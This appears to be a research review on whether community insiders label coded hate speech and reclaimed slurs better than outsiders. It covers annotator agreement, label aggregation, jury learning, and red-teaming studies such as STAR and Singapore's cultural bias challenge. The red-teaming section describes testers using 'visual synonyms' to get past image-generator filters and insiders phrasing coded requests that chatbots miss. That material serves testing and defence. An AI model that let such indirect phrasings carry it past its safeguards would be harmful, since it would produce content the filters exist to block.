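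Stereotypes can also influence labels. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that annotators found more hate speech in posts mentioning a group if they considered that group competent. The effect was small, at about 2 per cent more labels for each one-unit rise in perceived competence, but a group's perceived competence should have no bearing on whether a post attacks it.

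Demographics seem to be a poor guide to any one person's labels. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed three datasets in which many people had judged the same texts. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in labels for a given text. Overall, pairs of annotators agreed 63 to 71 per cent of the time, and belonging to the same group raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points.

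Wang and colleagues divide a label into three parts:

label = typical judgement of the text + shift for the annotator's group + individual remainder

The remainder is usually much larger than the shift, but remainders tend to cancel out when researchers average many people's labels, while a shift shared by the whole group does not. If the remainders are independent with variance σ², their average over n annotators has variance σ²/n. For a text that half of a group finds offensive, the standard error of the estimated share is about 35 percentage points with two annotators and 5 with 100. Two insiders' labels therefore cannot show how their community leans on a particular post, although their labels on many posts may show how those two people lean.

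The researchers' experiments with language models followed this pattern. Giving trained models an annotator's demographics and having them reason about these made predictions of individual labels slightly worse, but reduced the mean squared error in estimating the average judgement of all annotators from 0.120 to 0.075.

A person's past labels are more informative than their demographics. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, gave a language model different kinds of information about people it had not encountered in training. Examples of a person's earlier ratings improved its predictions most, followed by a short description of the person's values that another model had written from those ratings. Demographics came last on all but one of the datasets that included them, and helped little with hate speech. The exception was a survey of political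 opinions, where party affiliation was useful.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached a more favourable conclusion about demographics. They argue that earlier studies looked at too few characteristics at once. Combining education, politics, age, race and other details raised their F1 score for predicting individual hate speech labels from 0.415 to 0.725. But much of this gain depended on the software that represented the text. With a different encoder, RoBERTa, the score rose only from 0.702 to 0.710. On a second dataset, of toxic comments, the score with RoBERTa rose more, from 0.613 to 0.645.

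The gains may have another explanation. Zhang and Çöltekin tested their program on new texts, but many of the annotators had also supplied training labels. If a profile is detailed enough to fit only one annotator, the program can learn that person's habits without learning anything about a group. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found this in a language model they trained on five tasks, including judging offensiveness. Demographics improved its predictions mainly for annotators with a unique combination of characteristics. An arbitrary ID number for each annotator worked even better, and neither kind of information helped much with new annotators.

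Projects should therefore test the people they recruit instead of inferring from their identity which way their labels will lean. Having recruits label a few dozen trial posts would reveal more than a demographic form. Asking a language model to imitate a member of the group is not a reliable substitute. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that models playing such roles had biases that differed significantly from those of the people they were imitating.

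These findings don't show that insiders are unnecessary for coded language. The studies recorded characteristics such as age, race and education, but not whether someone had belonged to a gang or used a particular forum. They mostly measured how people's judgements differed on texts that everyone could understand. When the difficulty is knowing what a word means, experience of the community could matter far more than these results suggest.

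### Separating knowledge from error

If an insider's labels lean one way because the insider understands posts that others misread, the lean reflects knowledge. If the insider has misunderstood the posts or misapplied the project's rule, the lean is an error. Sometimes everyone understands a post but people disagree about how bad it is, and in a descriptive project neither side is then wrong.

Counting flags cannot distinguish these cases. Comparing insiders' labels with experts' labels cannot either, because the experts may be wrong. Hettiachchi and colleagues measured crowd workers' accuracy against expert labels but acknowledge that such labels are not equivalent to the truth.

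A better test would use pairs of posts in which the same expression is harmful in one and harmless in the other, and would establish the meanings with evidence from outside both groups. The invented figures below show how the results might look.

| | Flags on 100 harmful posts | Flags on 100 harmless posts | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Insiders who know the code better | 80 | 10 | 90 |
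| Insiders who are only stricter | 65 | 32 | 97 |
| Insiders who are only more lenient | 35 | 11 | 46 |

Knowledgeable insiders and merely strict ones both flag more posts than outsiders do. Knowledge increases correct flags and reduces false alarms, while strictness increases both, so an evaluator who looked only at the total number of flags could easily mistake one for the other.

The researchers could then explain each expression to the outsiders and have them label the posts again. If the outsiders' labels moved towards the insiders', the original gap was probably due to outsiders not knowing the expressions rather than to a different threshold, as may have happened in Chicago. Some outsiders might defer to the explanation, so it should cover only what the expression means, not whether the post is harmful.

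Rahman and colleagues offer a way to catch careless errors without assuming that annotators should agree. They split the decision into smaller questions and checked whether each person's answers were consistent. An annotator who identifies no target but labels a post as an attack on a group has probably made a mistake, whatever their background.

Researchers could detect favouritism by changing only the group named in a post. If the project's rule protects both groups equally, an annotator who flags only one version is probably biased. Researchers need to be careful when using this check on coded language, because changing the group or the speaker can change the meaning. For example, an insider may be right to label a reclaimed slur differently depending on who used it.

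## How far do insiders agree, and what should be done when they do not?

Two insiders can know what a word means and still disagree about whether a post using it should stay online. Reclaimed slurs are a good test of how often this happens, because members of the targeted group usually know both the insulting and the friendly uses.

### Community members label reclaimed slurs

Chance and colleagues gave 21 people 100 posts each to label, all containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Six had posts with a slur for gay men (the f-word), six with a slur for Black people (the n-word) and nine with a sexist insult (the b-word). For each post, they said whether the use was derogatory, what kind of reclamation it showed, if any, and whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, first supposing that the author belonged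 to the group and then that the author did not.

Krippendorff's alpha across all questions was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The table shows alpha for individual questions and the share of answers in favour of reporting, calculated from the published counts.

| | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Alpha, whether the use is derogatory | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
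| Alpha, kind of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Would report if the author is in the group (%) | 29 | 24 | 41 |
| Alpha for that question | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Would report if the author is an outsider (%) | 56 | 54 | 56 |
| Alpha for that question | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

The annotators tended to report a post more readily if they imagined that an outsider had written it, but they disagreed about which posts to report. Disagreement was greatest for the n-word when they imagined an outsider as the author. About half of their answers were then "report", and alpha was slightly negative. This implies that two annotators agreed, on average, on only about 47 per cent of posts, slightly less than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

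Annotators who follow different rules can produce a low agreement score even when they all understand the posts. If three people report every outsider who uses a particular word and three report nobody, the two groups will disagree on every such post. Counting how many posts each person reported would show whether this happened.

### What the annotators said in interviews

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest several reasons for the disagreement. One is that the annotators' communities were broader than the groups that use each word. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged mainly to cisgender gay men, which would make them an outsider to the word even though they were an LGBTQ annotator.

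Upbringing mattered too. One interviewee had grown up in Nigeria, where they heard other slurs more often than the n-word. People who labelled the b-word said older speakers mostly use it as an insult, while younger speakers are more likely to use it in a friendly way.

The annotators also lacked context, because they saw the text of a post but not the author's profile, the replies or the surrounding conversation. One interviewee said a flatly worded post "could be nothing or hate speech". One reader linked a joke about a "lemonade moment" to Beyoncé, while another thought the post was nonsense, and they chose opposite labels for its context.

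Chance and colleagues conclude that disagreement is an essential part of how communities understand reclaimed language. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a handful of insiders cannot be relied on to give one answer. It cannot show how divided the communities are, because the sample was small and came from networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. The annotators received no training, and some of the disagreement probably came from confusion. A few posts used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette, or the b-word for a dog. Annotators also left blank about 12 per cent of the required answers on the b-word.

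### Two datasets with higher agreement

Six gender-queer annotators agreed much more often in a similar project. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates, then inserted various LGBTQ slurs. Two annotators labelled each text harmful, harmless or uncertain, once as if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once as if the author were an outsider. Cohen's kappa was 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for outsiders.

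The annotators had a written definition of harm with 11 criteria, nine of which applied only to outsiders. A post by an in-group author could count as harmful only if it gave someone reasonable fear of injury or defended an oppressive system such as sexism. The definition therefore largely determined how annotators would label in-group speech before they read any texts. They labelled 15.5 per cent of texts harmful when the author was in the group and 82.4 per cent when the author was an outsider.

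The scores may also overstate agreement. Dorn and colleagues removed the worst disagreements, 88 cases in which one annotator chose "harmful" and the other "harmless", and may have done so before calculating kappa.

The kappas are also hard to reconcile with the published percentages. The annotators gave the same label to 83 per cent of texts with an in-group author. Two people who use three labels at similar rates will agree by chance at least a third of the time, so ordinary kappa could be at most (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.75. The researchers may have used a version of kappa that gives partial credit when one annotator is uncertain.

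*SLAyiNG*, the dataset of queer slang, had 33 volunteers label 20 sentences each. They received definitions of each slang term and of harm. The project measured their agreement with its lead annotator using Gwet's AC1. Agreement was 0.79 on whether the definition fitted the sentence, 0.66 on whether the sentence was harmful, and 0.22 on whether the sentence's author belonged to the group.

AC1 is much more generous than kappa or alpha when nearly all labels are the same. It corrects for chance in a different way. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is:

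AC1 = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − e), where e = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of labels that are "yes". Suppose two annotators each flag 5 of 100 sentences as harmful but never flag the same one. They agree only on the 90 sentences that neither flagged. With π at 0.05, e is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. Cohen's kappa for the same labels is about −0.05. AC1 can therefore be high even when annotators never agree that a sentence is harmful.

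Something like this seems to have happened in *SLAyiNG*, where Cohen's kappa was 0 for both word meaning and harm. The researchers had discarded sentences they considered harmful, although they deliberately included some uncertain ones in the volunteers' sample. The volunteers' labels are good evidence that the published sentences are mostly harmless, which was their purpose, but little evidence of whether the volunteers would agree on a disputed slur.

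### How much does the wording of the task explain?

Part of the gap between the projects comes from the choice of measure. Converting the alphas on reporting into percentages makes the results look closer.

| | Reclaimed-slur study | Gender-queer annotators | Queer-slang dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| Written definition of harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Author's identity | Annotators imagined both cases | Annotators imagined both cases | Annotators had to guess |
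| Agreement on harm, in-group author | Alpha 0.17 to 0.20 | Kappa 0.80 | AC1 0.66 (identity not fixed) |
| Agreement on harm, outsider | Alpha −0.06 to 0.25 | Kappa 0.60 | |
| Same label, in-group author (%) | About 61 to 70 | 83 | |
| Same label, outsider (%) | About 47 to 63 | 69.5 | |

A real difference remains, and the wording of the task probably accounts for much of it. Chance and colleagues told annotators to draw on their lived experience, not to answer as representatives of a community, and asked what each would want a moderation system to do. Dorn and colleagues asked whether a text met a list of criteria. A similar change from personal judgment to set criteria greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

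Both projects specified the author's identity, yet agreement stayed low where annotators had no definition to apply. An annotator who knows that an outsider wrote a post must still decide whether quoting a slur, or using it to mean a cigarette, should count as hate speech.

Internal work on *SLAyiNG* also suggests that clearer instructions help annotators agree. Four of the researchers labelled a trial set of 25 sentences, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. Average agreement then rose from 78 to 88 per cent on harm and from 53 to 75 per cent on the author's identity. However, the sample was small, and the researchers may have learned one another's opinions as well as the guidelines.

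The projects also used different texts, slurs and people, so it is unclear exactly how much the wording affected agreement. A direct test would give a definition to a random half of one group of insiders and have everyone label the same posts. Even a large rise in agreement would show only that insiders could apply the definition consistently, not that the definition was good.

### Drawing out experience before labelling

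Insiders might also disagree because some use their experience when labelling and others treat labelling as a routine classification task. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested this with 104 people in the United States and Canada. The researchers wrote 30 short posts about immigration, religion or gender that sound like ordinary opinion but borrow from hostile political talk, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

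Sixty people first read about a local dispute and then discussed it with a chatbot, which asked up to five questions about their own lives. A language model turned each conversation into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which the participant could reread while labelling. The other 44 went straight to labelling. Everyone rated ten posts for harm on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | No conversation | Conversation first |
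|---|---|---|
| People | 44 | 60 |
| Average harm rating | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Alpha, all posts | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| Alpha, immigration | 0.082 | 0.096 |
| Alpha, religion | 0.103 | 0.001 |
| Alpha, gender | 0.130 | 0.031 |
| Average entropy of ratings (bits) | 1.88 | 2.05 |

The conversation raised harm ratings and slightly lowered agreement. Both alphas are close to chance level, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose posts that people with different backgrounds would probably read differently. Entropy is another measure of how widely the ratings for a post were spread:

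entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of people who chose each rating. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same rating and about 2.32 bits if all five ratings are equally common. Entropy rose on 20 of the 30 posts.

About half of the participants had been recruited for relevant lived experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion. Their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the other participants' (p = 0.61). This result is a reason for caution about recruiting by categories this broad. The group with lived experience of gender issues, for example, included women of any sexual orientation. Someone can also migrate without learning how anti-immigrant groups talk.

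The conversation may have changed ratings simply by hinting that the researchers wanted people to notice harm. Munir and colleagues argue that such a hint would have pushed everyone towards the same answer, whereas the ratings spread out. But the hint might have influenced only some people, which would also spread the ratings.

The participants' written explanations are better evidence that they were drawing on their own knowledge. In an analysis of 240 explanations from 24 people, about 51 per cent of those written after a conversation appealed to the writer's own experience, group membership or familiarity with a way of talking, compared with 21 per cent of the others. Some people used their background to argue that a post was less harmful. However, five of the 12 first-person accounts that the researchers checked contained something the conversation did not support, so a few participants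 may have been prompted by experiences that the model had embellished.

Projects that study the range of opinion could use this method to collect fuller answers, but those that apply a fixed rule should probably avoid it, because it encourages annotators to consider things the rule may exclude.

### What a majority vote loses

Projects usually settle conflicting labels by majority vote, which is simple and gives software one label per post. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, criticises this practice for silencing minority views, which may include the insiders' reading of a code.

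*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a public collection of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on nearly half of the posts, and about 43 per cent of the disagreements in the test set were only over whether a post was hate speech or offensive.

These disagreements seem to come from judging the same evidence differently rather than from simple carelessness. The crowd workers had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58 per cent had highlighted largely the same words. This check is less useful for coded language, because two people can highlight the same word when only one of them knows its hidden meaning.

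The researchers trained one classifier on majority votes, one on the shares of annotators who chose each label, and one with a separate component for each of 106 annotators. All three correctly labelled 80 to 83 per cent of the posts on which annotators had agreed, but only 55 to 58 per cent of those on which they had not. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the training method cannot fix the problem. But accuracy requires one correct label per post. If two people call a post offensive and one calls it hateful, a classifier that predicts "hateful" is marked wrong, so accuracy cannot measure whether a classifier has learned the range of opinion.

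When the classifiers made mistakes on posts that annotators had called either hateful or offensive, average confidence was 0.71 for the classifier trained on majority votes and 0.50 for the one with separate annotators. Lower confidence in mistakes is useful to a platform, which could send uncertain cases to a person.

### Predicting the spread of labels

A label distribution records the share of annotators who chose each answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four people rating the sarcasm of a reply from 1 to 6. Two chose 1, one chose 2 and one chose 3, so the distribution is 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Engineers can train a model to predict these shares for new texts.

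Reflecting disagreement among annotators may not require training a new model. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 bullying comments on Instagram. Five crowd workers had rated the severity of each comment, and all five agreed on only 4.1 per cent. The researchers found that adjusting the output of a model trained on majority votes gave most of the benefit of training on the full distribution of ratings. The same was true for two other datasets, one on abuse and one on irony.

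A standard adjustment, called temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

If the scores for "harmful" and "harmless" are 2 and 0, the model gives "harmful" a probability of 88 per cent when T is 1 and 73 per cent when T is 2. Engineers choose T by checking the predictions against people's labels.

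Temperature scaling lowers the confidence of an overconfident model, but it cannot teach the model what coded language means. The temperature, T, is the same for every post and never changes which label has the highest score. If the model labels a threat as small talk, a higher T will only lower its confidence in that label.

A single distribution also doesn't show who disagreed. Bisharat and colleagues found that, on the irony data, predicted distributions matched both men's and women's judgements better than predicted majority votes did, but the gap in performance between the groups stayed the same. For coded language, a prediction that 30 per cent of people would flag a post could mean that a few oversensitive people dislike it or that every insider recognises a threat.

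### Modelling annotators one by one

A project can keep track of who disagreed by modelling each annotator. One of the two tasks in the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organised was to predict how particular people would label a text. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models examples of an annotator's earlier labels and found that the models could predict that person's new ones effectively (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). Combining the individual predictions also gave competitive estimates of the distribution of labels. The competition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference, so the method still needs testing on coded threats and slurs.

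Training a separate model for each annotator takes many labels from each person, which is a problem when a project has only a few insiders. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and trains a model for each group. This did better than both majority voting and one model per person. Grouping people by their labels also avoids assuming that everyone with the same identity thinks alike. However, a lone insider who knows a code might end up in a group of people who don't.

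*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) suggests adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to a model of the majority's judgements, so that it covers anything the majority or those groups would consider harmful. This could help with dog whistles that only the targeted group recognises. But the added rules can only make a text look more harmful, so this would be a poor choice for reclaimed slurs, where insiders who know that a post is friendly need to be able to overrule a majority that wants it removed.

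### Juries of chosen composition

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person running a system decide whose judgement counts. The software first learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The person running the system then specifies the composition of a jury, for example six women and six men. The software fills the seats with annotators who match, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

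In one study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries that reflected the dataset, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. This changed the classification of 14 per cent of comments. There was no independent record of which comments were toxic, so the changes were not necessarily improvements. But the study's software did predict individual annotators' ratings better than a conventional model, with an average error of 0.62 points on the rating scale instead of 1.05.

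An invented example shows how much the composition can matter. Suppose 6 insiders and 14 outsiders label a post, and 4 of the insiders and 2 of the outsiders flag it. The flagging rate is 4/6 for insiders and 2/14 for outsiders. The expected share of a jury that would flag the post is:

expected share = (insider seats × 4/6 + outsider seats × 2/14) / total seats

| Whose labels count | Expected share that flags (%) | Decision if half must flag |
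|---|---|---|
| All 20 people equally | 30 | Leave up |
| Jury of 6 insiders and 6 outsiders | 40 | Leave up |
| Jury of 8 insiders and 4 outsiders | 49 | Leave up |
| Jury of 9 insiders and 3 outsiders | 54 | Flag |
| Insiders only | 67 | Flag |

The rows use the same labels with different weights. Moving one seat from an outsider to an insider reverses the decision, so whoever assigns the seats may in effect choose the result, and could manipulate it deliberately.

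Expected shares also hide how much the result varies by chance from jury to jury. If the software draws each juror at random and may use the same person more than once, only about 49 per cent of juries with nine insiders and three outsiders would have seven or more members who flag the post. This is why Gordon and colleagues combine many juries. Combining juries removes this variation, but it cannot make up for having only six insiders. If four of the six flag the post, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all similar insiders who would flag it runs from about 30 to 90 per cent. Giving insiders nine seats does not narrow that range, because it only gives more weight to the views of the same six people.

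Before counting votes, the project should ask the six insiders what the post means. If four recognise a threat against a named person and the other two have never heard of that person, the two give no reason to overrule the four. Even a single insider could be right when everyone else disagrees, so the project should look for evidence such as earlier posts or a local news report. If all six recognise the reference but two think it is a joke between friends, the disagreement is about intent, and more context might settle it. A vote makes most sense when insiders agree on what a post means but differ over how bad it is.

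### The case for one rule

Even when insiders disagree about a post, a platform has to remove it, leave it up or do something in between, such as adding a warning. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that classifiers which separate hate speech from everything else need consistently labelled training data, so most datasets for them should ideally follow a prescriptive approach. Bhandari suggests basing the annotation rules partly on local hate speech law.

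Consistency matters to users as well as engineers. Someone whose post is removed can reasonably ask which rule it broke, and being told that seven of twelve simulated jurors disliked it is a poor answer. Röttger and colleagues note that written guidelines let people see the chosen view, examine it and challenge it. A majority vote among annotators who follow their own judgement gives users no stated view to challenge.

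But a rule can conceal a disagreement without resolving it. The six gender-queer annotators agreed closely under a definition that was lenient towards in-group authors, but some people in the reclaimed-slur study would probably have rejected that definition, since they wanted a moderation system to report many in-group posts. Someone has to choose which view to write down, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in the process. Guidelines also can't cover every post, so annotators will still have to use their own judgement in some cases.

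The two approaches can work at different stages. A platform could first collect insiders' judgements and reasons, and use the disagreements to find the questions its policy has to answer, such as whether a quoted slur counts and whether one member of a group may use the word to insult another. The platform would then choose its answers, publish them and train annotators to apply them. It should keep each person's original labels, because a later team may want to change the policy and could not tell from majority votes alone whom the old policy had overruled.

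The remaining hard cases could go to human reviewers, including insiders. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests ways of finding such cases automatically, including measuring disagreement among five AI agents. Measuring disagreement might work for familiar insults that people judge differently, but it would fail on a code that none of the agents knew, because all five would probably agree that the post was harmless.

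Reclaimed slurs pose a further problem, because a rule that depends on whether the author belongs to the targeted group is hard to enforce. Volunteers on *SLAyiNG* often could not tell this from a sentence. Chance and colleagues oppose using software to predict authors' identities, since this would support surveillance.

A system that ignores identity still relies on an assumption about it. When Chance and colleagues compared scores from Google's Perspective API with the share of annotators who would report each n-word post, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. The software was in effect scoring every post as if an outsider had written it. A platform could instead leave such posts up unless there is another sign of hostility, such as a threat or a complaint from the person addressed. It would miss some abuse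 by outsiders, but it would remove fewer friendly posts and would not need to ask anyone's race or sexuality.

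## Do insiders find more failures when they red-team a model?

Red-teaming involves provoking failures and judging whether they occurred, and being good at one does not make someone good at the other. A former drug dealer may know how to phrase a request so that a chatbot misses its meaning, yet be unable to tell whether the answer is dangerous. A woman who has received years of abuse may recognise a veiled insult at once but be bad at tricking a chatbot into producing one.

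A simple count of failures mixes the two skills:

recorded failure rate = f × r + (1 − f) × a

Here f is the share of conversations in which the model really failed, r is the share of those failures that the judges recognise, and a is the share of harmless conversations they wrongly flag. Suppose the model fails in 40 per cent of conversations and the judges wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest. Judges who recognise half of the failures will record a failure rate of 23 per cent, while judges who recognise nine in ten will record 39 per cent, although the attacks are identical. If a project uses insiders both to attack the model and to judge the results, and finds more failures, it cannot tell whether the insiders were better at attacking or at judging.

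### The STAR experiment

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google and Google DeepMind varied the two jobs, red-teaming and judging, separately. They had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary language model. Most of these people also judged conversations, but nobody saw the same conversation twice.

A program generated instructions for each attack, which specified a rule to break, how aggressive to be and a type of use to imitate, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The attacker chose the topic and talked to the model for about 16 turns on average. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the hate speech and stereotype attacks.

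Two judges then rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". The judges normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also had outsiders rate some conversations for comparison. The table shows how often each group of judges found a violation and how often each group of attackers succeeded.

| | In-group (%) | Out-group (%) | p-value |
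|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who found hate speech | 50 | 41 | under 0.01 |
| Judges who found stereotypes | 44 | 41 | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41 | 35 | 0.10 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26 | 29 | 0.30 |

Only the difference in judging hate speech is statistically significant. The paper is inconsistent about the combined result for hate speech and stereotypes. In-group judges found violations in 45 per cent of cases, but the out-group figure is 30 per cent in the text, 39 in the main table and 38 in an appendix. The 30 is probably a misprint, because a 15-point gap would have produced a much smaller p-value than the reported 0.01. The 39 is also odd, because the out-group rates for hate speech and stereotypes are both 41 per cent, so the combined rate should be about 41.

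### Are in-group judges more perceptive or stricter?

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that matching judges to the targeted group makes ratings more sensitive. The judges' written reasons partly support this. In-group judges more often marked a conversation as a violation when the model alluded to the group without naming it, or when it repeated a flattering stereotype. Out-group judges more often accepted a disclaimer or partial refusal as evidence that the model had behaved well.

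Out-group judges seemed more likely than in-group judges to fault the model for not challenging a user's offensive remark, even if the model had not endorsed it. The two groups therefore applied somewhat different standards as well as noticing different things.

There was no independent record of which conversations broke the rules, so the nine-point gap on hate speech could reflect better recognition of it, a lower threshold for flagging it, or both. The instructions also told matched judges that members of a group are best placed to assess harm to it, which could have encouraged some to look harder for harm. The two groups of judges also rated mostly different conversations, with only 17 per cent of those in the comparison going to both.

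### Did insiders attack more successfully?

In-group attackers did slightly better on one measure and slightly worse on the other. Neither difference is significant, but this does not establish that the groups were equally good. A p-value of 0.10 corresponds to a gap of about 1.64 standard errors, so the six-point gap for breaking any rule has a standard error of about 3.7 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore:

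6 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or about −1 to 13 points

The same method gives an interval of about −9 to 3 points for breaking the assigned rule. The first result is compatible with a useful advantage for insiders, and the second with a useful advantage for outsiders. The uncertainty may be larger than these intervals show, because each attacker held about 37 conversations on average and one person's attempts tend to be similar.

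The first measure may also depend as much on how attackers judge responses as on how well they attack. Only the attackers answered a question about rules other than the assigned one, so the measure probably relies on their own reports. In-group attackers may have noticed more violations without getting the model to commit more.

The study gave every attacker a rule and a target, so insiders gained nothing from knowing which harms to look for. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest treating the instructions as a starting point.

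Detailed instructions help a developer direct the testing. STAR compared a sample of its conversations with two earlier collections made under looser instructions. About a quarter of the STAR sample fell into a cluster about women and gender or race bias, compared with about 4 per cent of one earlier collection and 1 per cent of the other. This was not a controlled comparison, because the three projects used different people and models. Still, a developer that wants to test for a particular harm should probably ask red-teamers to look for it rather than rely on a diverse team to find it.

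### Arbitration

When two judges' ratings were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, Weidinger and colleagues sent the conversation to an arbitrator, who read it and both judges' reasons, then gave a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings. Arbitrators had to meet the same matching requirements as the judges.

In one case, the judges disagreed about a chatbot's reply to a user who described racism from white women. One thought the chatbot should not have discussed racism from white women specifically. The other objected to its reminder that not all white women are racist. The arbitrator saw merit in both complaints but decided that the chatbot had not broken the rule, because it had acknowledged the user's experience and rejected the stereotype.

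Unlike a majority vote, arbitration lets one judge affect the outcome by explaining a coded insult, because the arbitrator can check the explanation against the conversation. It cannot help if both judges miss the code. It also misses some disagreements, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one step apart, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions without involving an arbitrator. For coded language, a project would do better to have someone check every case where one judge reports a hidden meaning.

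Weidinger and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when they reduced the ratings to "broken" or "not broken". This agreement is well above chance but far below the 0.8 that researchers often expect of a fixed rule. The team considers it reasonable by the standards of earlier red-teaming studies. The ratings cover six policy areas, including some that medical professionals or fact-checkers judged, so alpha here does not measure agreement among members of one targeted group.

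Some of the disagreement came from gaps in the rules. Judges disagreed about whether a story containing stereotypes promotes them, and whether the model is to blame if a user tricks it into a harmful answer. The developer can settle these questions by rewriting the rules, but insiders can't settle them with their knowledge of the community.

### What AI companies report

Companies have used outside experts for years but publish little about how much the experts' backgrounds matter. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's work with outside testers since 2022. OpenAI chooses people according to the risks of each product, and may consider their profession, age, location and languages. For GPT-4, it prioritized science and cybersecurity.

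People testing the DALL-E image generators found that "visual synonyms" got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. A visual synonym resembles coded language because it describes something harmless that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system. Testers can therefore find indirect expressions that a filter misses, but these testers did not need to belong to a community that used the expressions, because anyone with enough imagination could have invented them.

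At OpenAI, too, outside testers attack the model, and the company then decides which of their examples its policies cover and whether they are violations. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that these testers may disagree with the company about what is acceptable. A former extremist could therefore find a coded request that the model answers, and an employee who doesn't know the code could dismiss it. To prevent this, testers should explain what the exchange means when they submit it. OpenAI already asks them to document their findings, often with notes on how they judged the risk.

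If an insider supplied a few examples of a code, a developer could in principle use a model to generate many more for testing. OpenAI did something similar for DALL-E 3, using GPT-4 to expand the red-teamers' prompts into a larger set for automated testing. Someone would still need to check that the generated examples used the code correctly.

According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, its safeguards team also works with outside experts to test models on topics covered by the company's usage policy. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's AI red team methods a needed first step* lists extremism and hate speech among the areas this kind of testing covers. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reports the company's view that crowdsourced red-teaming offers more breadth than depth. That is a reason to consult specialists, though they could all be proxy experts. STAR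 appears to be the only comparison a company has published of insiders and outsiders attacking the same model.

### Singapore's multicultural challenge

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) is the most detailed public account of cultural experts testing chatbots. It describes an exercise that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, looked for cultural bias in four models that are now old. They wrote ordinary requests instead of trying to hack the models.

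The experts contributed before they wrote any prompts. IMDA began with a list of nine kinds of bias based on an American test, and asked the experts which mattered most in their countries. Indian participants added caste, and South Koreans added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country often works against the young. An outsider working from the original list would not have been told to test for caste. STAR could not detect this kind of contribution, because its researchers had already chosen the harms and the groups.

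Some failures were also hard for an outsider to see. In one exchange, a model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners who had committed different offences. It gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk man an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The text contained no slur and did not mention race, but the participants recognised local stereotypes about each group. In another exchange, the Thai team gave a model an insulting and incorrect explanation of a Thai idiom, and the model repeated it. Only someone who knew the idiom would have noticed the mistake.

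The participants flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The acceptance rate was 49.2 per cent in English and 67.2 per cent in regional languages. IMDA takes this to indicate that the models' safeguards were weaker outside English, but acknowledges that participants' language skills may have affected the result.

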